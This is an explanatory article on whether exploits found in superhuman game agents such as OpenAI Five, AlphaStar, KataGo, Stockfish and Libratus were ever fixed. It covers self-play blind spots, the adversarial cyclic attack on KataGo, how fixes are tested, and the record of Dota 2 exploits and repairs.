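# Whether exploits found in superhuman game agents were ever fixed

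## Game agents, exploits and what counts as a fix

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses its own moves in a game such as chess, Go or poker. Since IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, developers have built agents that defeat leading human players in one game after another. Several of these agents have also lost, sometimes to ordinary players, when an opponent steered them into a situation they handled badly. These defeats are well known, but much less is known about whether the developers then changed the program, whether anyone tried the winning trick on it again, and whether people who looked for a new trick found one.

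Most of the evidence comes from five agents. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were retired after public showcases, the Go program KataGo and the chess engine Stockfish stayed in development, and the poker program Libratus was repaired during a match.

### The agents, and how far "superhuman" applies to each

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling one "hero", try to destroy the other side's base. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that the match used a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let one player control several units. The agent then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting as wins the 3,140 games that its human opponents abandoned. Before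 those games, OpenAI (2019) had announced that it was retiring the agent as a competitor.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds up an economy and an army as one of three "races". Calling it superhuman needs some qualification. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that it reached Grandmaster, the top league of the official online ladder, with all three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. The final version won 61 of its 90 ladder games, a very good record against strong opponents, but lost the other 29. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), the professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. AlphaStar also played under anonymous accounts, which gave opponents little chance to study it, and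 Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions do not directly measure how well it would withstand exploitation in repeated play.

KataGo is an open-source program for Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture enemy groups by enclosing them. Its creator, Wu, described it in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). Its strength depends on how far it looks ahead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that the version they studied played at the level of a weak professional without looking ahead, and better than any human when it looked ahead a modest amount.

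Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers have been improving since 2008. No human has a realistic chance against it in an even match, and its developers test it against other engines and its own earlier versions.

Libratus played heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. In January 2017 it played four professionals who specialised in that game. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, reports that Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand over 20 days and 120,000 hands.

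All of these are claims about average results. Only the Libratus match gave top professionals weeks to look for weaknesses, with prize money that depended on how well each of them did. An agent can be superhuman on average and still make mistakes in rare positions that a club player would avoid. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) use a stricter standard. They call a system "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over for a few decisions without hindsight, would consistently do substantially better.

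### What an Elo rating measures

Players and programmers usually express average strength as an Elo rating. If one player stands D points above another, the formula for that player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 70-point rating lead has an expected score of 0.60, or 60 wins in 100 games. A 240-point lead raises it to 0.80. Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's rating at about 4,500 when it examines 512 positions per move, on a scale where the best human was rated 3,845. With that 655-point gap, the human's expected score is about 0.02, or roughly one win in 44 games.

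The estimate is based on a chain of matches between programs, so it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. Exploits break this assumption. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program meant only to find an exploit in another agent, called the victim. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. That result alone would rate the adversary about 600 points above KataGo, yet human amateurs beat it. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that an agent has no exploits.

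### Self-play and the situations it leaves out

Self-play is training in which an agent learns from games against copies or past versions of itself. KataGo, for example, began with random moves. For any position, its neural network mainly outputs a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). The same network plays both sides of each training game, using a search through possible future moves. Training then shifts the policy towards the moves that came out best in the search and the value towards the actual result, and the improved network plays the next batch of games.

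In self-play, the network learns only from positions that its own games produce. If no copy of the network plays toward a certain kind of position, the training data contain few or no examples of it, and the network's estimate there is an extrapolation. In theory, some idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, but actual training covers a tiny part of a game like Go, which has around 10^172 possible positions. Exploits that are simple to find will probably turn up in self-play, where the network learns to counter them, so the ones that survive tend to be unusual.

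An early attack on KataGo shows how badly a neural network can extrapolate. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that got KataGo, playing without look-ahead, to pass when passing would end the game in a loss. This worked in 247 of 250 games, and each time KataGo's network put its chance of winning above 99.5%. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the final scores of those games with a mean squared error of 3.18, compared with 49,742 for KataGo's. So a neural network can learn to judge such positions, but KataGo's had presumably never needed to, as the researchers also conjecture.

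Another known fault of self-play is that an agent can learn to beat its predecessor while forgetting how to beat older versions. DeepMind explains this with rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that favours rock gives way to one that favours paper, then scissors, then rock again. The usual remedy is to keep old versions as opponents. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. This guards against forgetting, but it doesn't expose the agent to situations that every past version avoided. AlphaStar started out by imitating human games, and its training also included "exploiter" agents trained to beat the current main agents and so expose their flaws. Of the training schemes described here, this comes closest to making the search for exploits part of training.

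It is not settled how much self-play is to blame. Tseng and colleagues call it a likely cause of KataGo's best-known weakness, the cyclic attack, in which the program misjudges a ring-shaped group of its own stones and loses it. They based this on ruling out one other explanation, the type of neural network, but did not train a comparable agent without self-play. Stockfish has a different history. Programmers wrote its search by hand, and it has used a neural network to help evaluate positions only since 2020.

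### Search and visits

Before each move KataGo grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Visits are the number of positions it examines in this way, and more visits mean stronger play. To decide where to look next, it follows at each branching the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here V is the average estimated result of the positions examined so far after that move, P is the probability that the policy gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried any move from the same position, and n is the number of times it has tried this one. The V term favours moves that have looked good so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the policy rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

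Suppose two moves have the same V, but the policy gives one a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.001. The unlikely move's bonus overtakes the favourite's only after about 500 visits to the favourite, so a search of 100 visits will miss the unlikely move even if it is the one that saves the game. KataGo adds random noise to P during training so that such moves are occasionally tried. Even when the search does look at the right move, the same network, with the same gaps, evaluates the resulting position.

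More visits can still defeat a weak exploit. The passing trick won all 160 games against KataGo without search, won 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits, and had stopped working by 32 visits. Any claim about an exploit in Go therefore needs to include the visit count. Tseng and colleagues treat KataGo as superhuman from 64 visits, while Wang and colleagues had earlier put the threshold at about 128. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had no equivalent setting, since both took their actions directly from the network without searching ahead.

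### Exploits, blind spots and fixes

An exploit is a way of playing that reliably beats an agent by leading it into situations it handles badly, rather than by playing better overall. Someone who trains a Go program stronger than KataGo has therefore not found an exploit. As a sign of an exploit, Wang and colleagues look for a loop in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the adversary. Reliability matters because a single loss among thousands of games could be luck. OpenAI Five lost 42 of its public games, but a team has found an exploit if it can win the same way repeatedly.

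A blind spot is the underlying weakness that one or more exploits use. People don't observe it directly but infer it when several exploits seem to work for the same reason, and they can misjudge how far it extends. In the Go experiments of Tseng and colleagues, versions of an attack looked nearly identical to human players but differed enough for the network that learning to stop one did not reliably stop the next.

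A fix is a change to the agent that stops a known exploit from working. The change may be more training, a hand-written rule or an addition to a stored strategy. Withdrawing the agent or changing the match rules to ban the exploit does not count.

Fixes differ in how much they cover. The narrowest fix stops only the reported exploit, so the play that used to win now loses. A broader fix also stops variants that differ in place, timing or shape but lead the agent into the same mistake. A complete fix removes the underlying weakness, so no exploit of that kind remains.

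That last claim is very hard to establish. Game theorists define a strategy's exploitability as how much more it would lose, on average, to the worst possible opponent than a perfect strategy would. Brown and Sandholm could calculate it exactly for smaller versions of poker. The full game that Libratus played, with about 10^161 decision points, is far too large for that calculation, and so is Go. In games of that size, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't rule out weaknesses that the attacker missed.

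### Two ways to test a fix

A repeat test plays the known exploit against the changed agent. A fresh-attack test lets attackers search again for exploits against it. An agent can pass the repeat test and still fail the fresh-attack test.

Suppose a program plays a naval board game well but takes no account of its own ships' fuel, which can run out. A player notices that its flagship will chase a decoy into the north-east corner, run out of fuel and sink, and wins 95 games out of 100 this way. The developer adds ten thousand practice games that start with a decoy in that corner. The player tries the same moves again and loses all 100 games, so by the repeat test the exploit is fixed. Another player then gets a week alone with the new version, tries the decoy in the south-west corner and wins 90 games out of 100. The program had learned to avoid the north-east corner but still took no account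 of fuel, which was the original flaw.

A repeat test is easy to run and gives a clear answer. The value of a fresh-attack test depends on how hard the attackers tried and what they had to work with. If the second player had looked for an hour and found nothing, that would be weak evidence of a fix. In the Go experiments the attackers had "gray-box" access, which meant they could run the victim's network on any position but could not read its weights. The victim stayed frozen while they trained against it, and the researchers recorded the computing power each attack used as a share of the computing power used to train the victim.

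An adversary trained from an older, successful attack tends to find close variants of it. Tseng and colleagues therefore also started some runs from an early version of their adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, so that training might find a different one.

### The possible outcomes

For each reported exploit the record can end in one of five ways:

- Fixed, and passed a fresh-attack test. Attackers made a serious new search against the changed agent and found no reliable exploit of the same blind spot.
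- Fixed, and passed only a repeat test. The known exploit fails, but either nobody searched for new ones or somebody did and succeeded. The flagship program belongs here.
- Changed but never tested again. The developers altered or retrained the agent, perhaps for unrelated reasons, and nobody has published a trial of the old exploit against the new version.
- Never changed. The agent stayed as it was when the exploit came to light.
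- Judged not worth fixing. The developers knew of the exploit, considered a change and decided that it would cost too much, for instance in ordinary playing strength.

These outcomes describe individual exploits, so one agent can appear under several of them. "Judged not worth fixing" requires a statement from the developers, because silence could also mean that they never looked. "Never changed" is less certain for an agent that only its developer can run, because the developer may have repaired a private copy without publishing anything about it.

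## Four views of what the record shows

Researchers, programmers and players have drawn different conclusions from these cases. Some think a blind spot is easy to fix once someone finds it. Others think only the individual exploit is easy to fix, because the fix does not work against variants. A more cautious view is that retired agents such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar provide no evidence either way, because nobody tested them again. Some chess programmers argue that certain weaknesses are better left unfixed.

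### A blind spot is cheap to fix once found

If a blind spot comes from a gap in the self-play games, the program's mistakes may come more from lack of practice than from a limit on what it can learn. The remedy is to add such positions to the training games and train as usual, without anyone having to work out the correct moves by hand.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) took this view of a program that came before OpenAI Five and played a one-against-one version of the game. The developers had just fixed a weakness by adding an opponent's unusual choice of items to the training. When players at a public event found three more ways to win, OpenAI wrote that fixing them "would be similar". It limited this claim to the one-against-one game and said that the five-a-side game would require a system that could handle strange situations it had never encountered.

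*Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, describes how KataGo's developer trained the Go program on a famously hard problem from a collection dating back to 1713. Earlier Go programs had almost completely failed at this problem. About 70% of the training games started from positions in it, and the developer gave KataGo no hints about which moves people thought best. After a week on 28 graphics processors, the program played the problem well and suggested new moves in the main line. It is debatable whether this was a small amount of computation, because KataGo's whole previous training run had taken 19 days on similar hardware. Training on this one problem therefore took at least a third as much computing time as training the program from scratch, and the post ends with the question of whether there is a more general remedy.

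A contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on a Go server's forum, gives a reason to expect that the repairs will eventually be complete. Programs that label images can learn to resist one pattern of misleading noise and remain just as vulnerable to a slightly different one. Each known attack on Go programs, by contrast, had exploited a kind of mistake that people could name, such as passing too early or misjudging ring-shaped groups. A program might learn to avoid these one at a time until no obvious ones were left. Its network would only need to be roughly right about each, because search would correct the remaining errors.

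Another contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS* cites ladders as a precedent. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every move. Early self-taught Go programs misread ladders, and KataGo's solution did not seem to open a new blind spot elsewhere. A later post in the thread explains that KataGo gets basic ladders right because it contains hand-written code for them, though extra training improved its handling of some less common ladders. This weakens the precedent, because the main repair is evidence that a programmer can close a well-defined blind spot, not that more training examples can.

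### One exploit is cheap to fix, but its variants are not

Tseng and colleagues agree with part of this. In their Go experiments, defending against a fixed attack took few resources compared with finding it. But none of the three defences they tried withstood newly trained adversaries, and most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the cyclic attack. *Beyond the Board* (2024), their summary for a wider audience, states that the robustness gained in training did not transfer to adversaries the program had not encountered. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that such vulnerabilities "will be difficult to eliminate".

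Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested a reason in an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Fights around a ring-shaped group differ in the size of the ring, the empty space it encloses, the condition of the enemy stones inside it, and the number of free points beside each group, among other things. Even ten such features with two possibilities each would give 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of fight, and training on 100 of them would leave more than 900. Ordinary fights in Go are just as varied, but self-play explores them reasonably well. Rings are rare in self-play, and too little of what the network learns from other fights seems to carry over. Once an adversary finds one gap that wins, its training doesn't reward it for finding another, so each attack probably reveals only one or two of many flaws.

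Wu had earlier proposed, in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, that the network judges a group by something like following its stones in every direction and adding up the features that keep it alive. On a large ring this count never ends, so it includes the same features repeatedly. He described this as an oversimplified account of his best understanding. The shortcut works in more than 99.9% of natural cases, so ordinary training does little to replace it with a harder method. If he is right, a network might learn exceptions for the rings it has trained on and keep using the shortcut on others.

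There is less evidence from other games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern on small StarCraft II maps, where an existing defence failed once the attackers retrained under changed conditions. The victims were much simpler agents than AlphaStar.

A lasting repair may still be possible. Tseng and colleagues found that their defences made attacks harder, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. They also note that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the cyclic attack. The difficulty therefore seems to come from how these programs learn, and another training method might remove it.

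### Retired agents show nothing either way

Suppose two people disagree about OpenAI Five. One believes that another month of training would have closed its weaknesses, and the other believes that players would have kept finding new ones. Both would expect the same record after the agent's retirement, with no repaired version and no further games. In terms of probability, the comparison is

P(no later test | easy to repair) / P(no later test | hard to repair)

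If this ratio is about 1, the absence of a test should not change anyone's mind.

The ratio is close to 1 only if the developers' reasons for stopping had nothing to do with the difficulty of repair. Some evidence supports this for OpenAI Five. OpenAI announced the agent's retirement before its public games, so its losses in those games cannot have prompted the decision. If a developer had tried to repair an agent, failed and then withdrawn it, the difficulty of repair would explain the missing test, although outsiders might never learn of the attempt.

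People who think that results from Go apply to the retired agents can point out that both kinds of program learned largely through self-play. The Jane Street post raises the suspicion that blind spots in Go programs are related to the failings of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. This is a reasonable guess, but similar failures can have different causes. Even a shared cause would not show whether the same repair would have worked for an agent that played a game with hidden information and did not use search. The argument from missing tests concerns only whether repairs would have worked, and recorded defeats are still good evidence that a weakness existed.

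### Developers leave many weaknesses alone for good reason

Chess programmers have made this argument about Stockfish, whose developers accept a change only after it passes test games. One recurring example is the fortress, a position in which the side with fewer or weaker pieces cannot lose because the opponent has no way to break through. A commenter on the essay *Generalisation isn't actually that important* says that fortresses are fairly rare and that detecting them has not added enough strength to justify more complicated code. The commenter also thinks that building a slightly weaker Stockfish that handled them correctly would not be very difficult.

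Some arithmetic shows why a sensible developer might decline. Let f be the share of games in which a weakness affects the result, g the average number of points that a repair would save in those games, and c the expected score per game that the repair would lose everywhere else. The repair pays only if

f × g > c

Between equal opponents, one Elo point is worth about 0.0014 points per game. A repair that turns a loss into a draw gains half a point in that game. If the repair lowers the agent's rating by one Elo point elsewhere, the weakness has to decide at least one game in about 350 for the repair to break even.

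Several contributors to the chess forum TalkChess think that real cases fall below thresholds of this kind. In *Draw by repetition* (2022), one says that mistakes in handling repeated positions would be "too rare to matter" in matches between engines. Another, in *is this a fortress?*, says the same of positions where engines overvalue the queen. A programmer in *Stockfish bug* defends the principle, writing that "it can be a design decision to accept imperfection". Outside chess, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) similarly says that testing agents only by their worst case can be too conservative when little is at stake.

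The weak part of the calculation is f, which is small while opponents are not looking for the flaw. An opponent who knows about the flaw can steer towards it in every game. Ring-shaped groups seldom matter in ordinary Go, yet an adversary used them to beat KataGo almost every time. The argument is therefore persuasive for an engine that mostly plays other engines, but much less so for one facing an opponent determined to beat it.

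The answer also depends on what the program is for. Many people use chess engines to analyse positions, and a contributor to *Stockfish 5* complained that the developers were pursuing Elo at the expense of accurate analysis. Someone replying to the comment on fortresses argued that even a working special rule for fortresses would treat only a symptom of a deeper flaw, which is that the engine evaluates a position piece by piece where a person would see it as a whole.

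### Where the views are compatible

These views are largely compatible. An exploit can be easy to fix while its variants still work, which is consistent with both OpenAI's 2017 remark and the Go experiments. A repair that needs little computing power may still not be worth making if it slightly weakens the program in the most common positions. The argument about retired agents limits only what can be concluded from those agents, so it doesn't affect any claim about KataGo or Stockfish.

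Some of the disagreement comes from different standards. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. A developer who cares about the average can reasonably ignore a weakness that a researcher studying the worst case would call serious.

Whether the list of weaknesses ends is still disputed. If programs learn general concepts, a modest number of repairs should leave nothing easy to exploit, but if they mostly learn the cases they have practised, attackers will keep finding variants for a long time.

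### Four points that the cases can decide

The most basic question is whether anyone made and tested a fix. OpenAI's statement that repairs would be easy was a forecast, and only a test of a changed agent can confirm it. Good evidence would be a dated change to the agent, followed by a repeat test that the new version passes. If the exploit still works, or the developers tried to repair it and gave up, that is evidence against the forecast. A later version that loses less often is ambiguous evidence, because it may avoid the position without having learned to play it.

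The best evidence on whether a fix carries over to variants is a fresh-attack test with determined attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* shows how easily such a test can mislead. It tested six defences against 432 attackers, each with different training settings, and the settings that worked best against one defence often failed against others. An agent's survival against attackers tuned for a different agent is therefore weak evidence. A new exploit shows that the blind spot is still open only if it relies on the same mistake. One that relies on an unrelated mistake still makes it less likely that few weaknesses are left.

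The resources needed for repair have to be measured in both computation and lost playing strength. The amount of computation depends on whether the search for attacks is included. When Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence over nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. Later training counts too, and KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes training on blind spots as still under way through 2025. A broad fix that needed a small share of the original training computation, with the search for attacks included, would be evidence that repair requires few resources, while a total that kept growing as new variants appeared would be evidence against it.

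The effect of a repair on playing strength is best measured by a long series of ordinary games between versions that differ only in the repair. A clear loss of strength would support leaving the weakness alone, while equal results or a gain would undermine that argument. In *Stockfish bug*, a programmer who had recorded a slight gain from a similar repair to his own engine objected that failing to prove a gain does not prove a loss. The Stockfish team says that version 18 evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions and is up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17. This counts against the view that such improvements must reduce strength, but the release combined many changes, so the effect of this one is unknown. In Go, Tseng and colleagues see no fundamental conflict between ordinary strength and resistance to attack. If they are right, any loss would come from limits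 on training time or network size.

When no test took place, what can be inferred depends on who could have run one and whether they had a reason to. Anyone can download KataGo or Stockfish, so years without a reported exploit would be at least weak evidence that none is easy to find. For a retired agent, the absence of reports could reflect lack of access. It would be more informative if the developer had kept a record of failed repairs, or if someone played new games against a surviving copy. Libratus is an intermediate case, because its developers made repairs overnight and the same professionals played it again the next day.

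## Dota 2: were the holes that players found ever closed?

OpenAI has described one fix, made in August 2017, aimed at a trick that beat its Dota 2 programs. Players found more tricks that same month, and 29 teams beat OpenAI Five in April 2019, but OpenAI has described no fixes in response to either. It made its agent much stronger between those dates, but that doesn't mean it closed particular holes.

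### The magic wand

According to Peng's *OpenAI’s Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018), OpenAI's 2017 agent played a one-against-one game, which a player won by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a defensive tower. The agent trained with a few dozen "item builds" (sets of items for a hero to buy) from a list OpenAI had approved, rather than choosing its own equipment.

On 7 August 2017, the professional player Pajkatt won one of his three games against the agent, after buying a magic wand unusually early. A wand gains a charge when a visible enemy casts a spell nearby, and its owner can use the charges to recover health. Pajkatt lured the agent into a fight and then healed himself. OpenAI explained that the agent was generally very good at judging who would win a fight but had never faced an early wand. The developers added Pajkatt's build to their list of item builds and continued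 training.

The agent then beat three more leading players, winning ten games to none against Arteezy on Wednesday, six to none against Sumail on Thursday, and two to none against Dendi on Friday. OpenAI does not report whether any of them bought an early wand, so these games can't be treated as a repeat test of that tactic. They also don't isolate the effect of the new build, because the agent was improving quickly in every respect. After his losses, Sumail played Wednesday's version and won two of three games.

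Some indirect evidence suggests that the agent learned to play against wands. Sumail noticed that it cast its main attacking spell, the "raze", from places where he could not see it. An unseen spell does not charge the opponent's wand, a rule the developers had not known. The agent may have picked up this habit from the new build, or from other builds that included wands later in the game. Published sources report a change in response to the wand exploit, but no later test of it.

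That week OpenAI also fixed a fault that its own staff had found. At about 1 p.m. on Wednesday, the newest version was losing a lot of health in the opening exchange because it was baiting other copies of itself into attacking. Further self-play fixed this by teaching the agent to counter the bait, but Arteezy was due at 4 p.m., so in the meantime the staff used Monday's version for the opening and the new version for the rest. They finished with twenty minutes to spare. The team could therefore patch a known fault within hours when it had a reason to.

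### More variety in training

The closest thing to a repeat test of the one-against-one agent is in OpenAI (2018), the post that introduced OpenAI Five. A test player had been beating the agent consistently. Its training games already randomized properties such as a unit's health, speed and starting level. The developers increased this randomization, and the player began to lose.

Here the same person played before and after the change, which we can't say of the wand case. But OpenAI doesn't give the exact date, the number of games or how the player had been winning. The old method may have stopped working, or the agent may simply have become too strong for that player.

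This repair was also broader than adding one item build. The developers made all of the agent's training games less uniform, so they did not need to know what it was missing. OpenAI Five inherited the approach, including for items. Berner and colleagues describe how training started from a standard build for each hero, deleted some items at random and inserted others from a record of what people usually bought for that hero. That would expose the agent to far more combinations than a list of a few dozen builds. It would still show rare items less often than popular ones, and Pajkatt had won with a rare choice.

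### Three tricks from a public event

After Dendi's defeat, visitors to The International, the annual Dota 2 championship, could play against the agent. Valve, the game's developer, offered 50 prizes for beating it, and htxt reports that players had claimed them all by the end of the night. OpenAI counted more than 1,000 games and sorted the winning methods into three groups.

One method, which OpenAI called creep pulling, used "creeps", the weak soldiers that each base sends out in regular waves. A player went behind the agent's outer towers, got the newly created creeps to chase them, and kept running. After several waves, dozens of creeps were following the player, and the agent's tower eventually fell by attrition. Dota players also use "pulling" for luring their own creeps towards neutral monsters, so a later mention of pulling against OpenAI Five may not refer to the same trick.

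Another method was to buy two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, which together made the player's hero much faster than the agent's. The player could then get a quick first kill and needed only one more to win. The remaining method was to hit the agent with three to five razes in quick succession at the very start of the game. Several players with matchmaking ratings of 6,000 to 7,000 managed this, at a time when 58% of players were rated below 3,000. It took so much skill that it is doubtful whether it counts as an exploit rather than good play.

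OpenAI predicted that these fixes would resemble the one for the magic wand. That is plausible for the two items, since the developers could have added them to the approved list. Creep pulling is harder to fix this way because it needs no special item. To learn a response, the agent had to face a training opponent that ran around with a crowd of creeps behind it, and self-play had apparently not produced one. The developers would have had to script such an opponent or find another way to induce the behaviour.

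There is no sign that OpenAI fixed the agent's weakness to any of the three methods. It moved on to the five-a-side game, where it thought these tricks would not be exploits. In its June 2018 post, OpenAI mentions that dozens of professionals practised against the one-against-one agent in the months after the event, but it doesn't mention a fix. In April 2019 it wrote that it had known the agent "would be exploitable through clever strategies". This wording suggests that OpenAI left the weaknesses in place, but doesn't prove it.

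Irpan (2019), a blog post on OpenAI Five's match with the champions, describes the version the public played as an older one. If so, some of the tricks might already have failed against the newest version. OpenAI's account does not mention this and treats all three tricks as problems still to be fixed. As far as the public record goes, they belong under "never changed".

### Faults that the developers fixed in OpenAI Five

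While training OpenAI Five, OpenAI did make changes aimed at particular faults, but its own staff had noticed those faults during training. Two of these changes show how uncertain the results of a targeted fix can be.

Roshan is a powerful monster that gives a large reward to the team that kills it. Early in training the agent was too weak to kill Roshan and learned to stay away, and it kept doing so even after it had become strong enough to win the fight. The developers gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, so that the agent would sometimes find it easy to kill. Peng reports that this worked, but that the agent then spent too much time checking on Roshan and trying to kill it.

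The agent had also learned to move all five heroes along one of the map's three main paths, giving up the resources on the other two. The developers assigned each hero to certain paths in training and penalised it for leaving them. Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without this rule and found it made little difference, at least early in training. Without that comparison, observers would probably have credited the rule with the agent's improvement.

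### The defeats of August 2018 and the recovery

On 5 August 2018 OpenAI Five won two of three games against a team of commentators and former professionals. OpenAI (2018) attributes the loss to the audience, which deliberately picked bad heroes for the agent. Before play began, the agent estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%, so it recognised that its line-up was weak. Opponents could not force such a line-up on an agent that picked its own heroes.

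The defeats at The International later that month were more serious. On 22 August the agent lost to paiN Gaming, a professional team from Brazil. Before the next match, according to The Register's *Game over, machines* (2018), the programmers lowered the training rewards for intermediate successes such as gaining gold, hoping the agent would concentrate on winning. It lost again the next day, to a team of Chinese star players.

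It is hard to say why the agent lost. Only a few days before the event, OpenAI had begun training it under a rule that gave it one vulnerable courier to carry items instead of five invulnerable ones. Peng reports that the switch made the agent play worse. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says the switch did not cause the defeats and attributes them to too little training, software bugs and the remaining hand-written rules. Berner and colleagues add that in the last days before the event the team had repeatedly adjusted the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network. Neither defeat revealed a repeatable way to beat the agent, so these were losses to strong opponents more than exploits.

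OpenAI credited the recovery to training, one of the remedies it had listed. By April 2019 the agent had used eight times as much computation as at The International. It beat the 2018 version in 99.9% of games, although OpenAI warned that the comparison favoured it, because both played on a version of Dota 2 that only the newer agent had trained on. The developers removed only some of the hand-written rules. In December 2018 they let the network decide when to pay for a dead hero's immediate return, but scripts still bought the items and controlled the courier when the project ended.

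The list of major matches in the paper by Berner and colleagues shows how the results changed.

| Date | Opponents | Games won by OpenAI Five | How the heroes were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2 of 3 | Draft in two games, audience in one |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 of 3 | Draft |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then Chinese star players | 0 of 2 | Line-ups set in advance |
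| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 of 3 | Line-ups from The International in two games, draft in one |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 of 4 | Line-up from The International in one game, draft in one, identical teams in two |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3 of 3 | Draft, reversed in one game |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2 of 2 | Draft |

The agent won all twelve of the listed games it played after The International. In three of them it played with the line-ups from that event, including two games just six weeks later. This is fair evidence that it no longer lost with those heroes, but the opponents were different. The list contains no rematch with paiN Gaming or the Chinese team, so nobody can tell whether their style of play would still have worked.

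OG, the world champions, tried to exploit the agent. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that they chose their first line-up to target its supposed weaknesses against early ambushes and randomness. They lost, but their player Johan "N0tail" Sundstein still thought the agent had flaws, particularly in how it handled what each side could see of the map. OG played only two games against it, and Irpan quotes Sundstein as expecting them to win at least one of five more, and to win very reliably by the time they had played fifty.

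### Four days in the Arena

On 15 April 2019, OpenAI announced that it was retiring OpenAI Five and invited the public to play against it from 18 to 21 April in an event called the Arena. The developers wanted to learn how far people could exploit the agent or otherwise beat it reliably.

Irpan had predicted that somebody would find a "cheese", players' slang for a trick that wins against an unprepared opponent. He argued that the number of people trying would matter more than their skill. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came only after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. ONE Esports names the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and mentions allegations of cheating.

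By the end, 3,193 teams had played 7,257 competitive games, and 29 of the teams had won 42 games between them. Without the 3,140 games that people abandoned, some of them straight after the choice of heroes, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, slightly less than the published 99.4%:

4,075 / 4,117 ≈ 99.0%

The correction raises the share of games lost from 0.6% to 1.0%. GamesBeat gives the lower number of wins with the higher percentage, and the two do not match. Neither figure is exact, because some abandoned games ended for technical or personal reasons and the humans might have won a few of them.

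The agent's average win rate over thousands of teams is also a poor measure of how it did against the most dangerous opponents. GamesBeat puts the win rate of teams with at least one victory at 24%. If that figure pools all their games, their 42 wins came from about 42 / 0.24 = 175 games, and the agent won only about three-quarters of them. This group is biased because it leaves out equally good teams that never had a lucky game, but its members still won far more often than the public as a whole.

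One team won ten games. That leaves 32 wins for the other 28 teams, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams won three games in a row, but that would require at least 34 wins among those 28 teams, two more than these totals allow. Counting by team may also miss repeat wins by individual players. GamesBeat reports 115 winning players, while 29 full teams would have 145 places, so some people probably won with more than one team.

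WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* describes the ten wins as a streak. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so this team's chance was probably well above even. Either it had found an exploit or it was very good at playing this opponent. In WIN.gg's view, two teams had worked out the best strategy, but none of the three outlets (WIN.gg, GamesBeat and Engadget) describes how they won.

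Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue "every weakness". He added that nobody had found the kind of easily executed exploit that hand-programmed bots suffer from. The figures support this second claim. An easy trick would have spread within hours and produced hundreds of defeats, whereas the winners were mostly experts, with an average rating of 6,500. But a trick that only experts can carry out can still be an exploit. The search was also broad but lasted only the 78 hours that the Arena was open.

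### Whether the Arena version kept learning

WIN.gg reports that OpenAI had disabled the agent's learning during the Arena, so every team faced the same version. Engadget describes that version as the one that beat OG. If the agent had kept learning, it might have closed a hole while people were still using it.

Berner and colleagues, however, say the training run continued until 22 April, the day after the Arena closed. They estimate that training had used 770 petaflop/s-days of computation when the agent played OG on 13 April and 820 when OpenAI switched it off. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.) That is an increase of 50 in nine days, or 5.6 a day, compared with an average of 770 / 180 = 4.3 a day over the 180 days of actual training before the match. The totals are rough, give or take 50, but training seems to have continued at about its normal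 pace.

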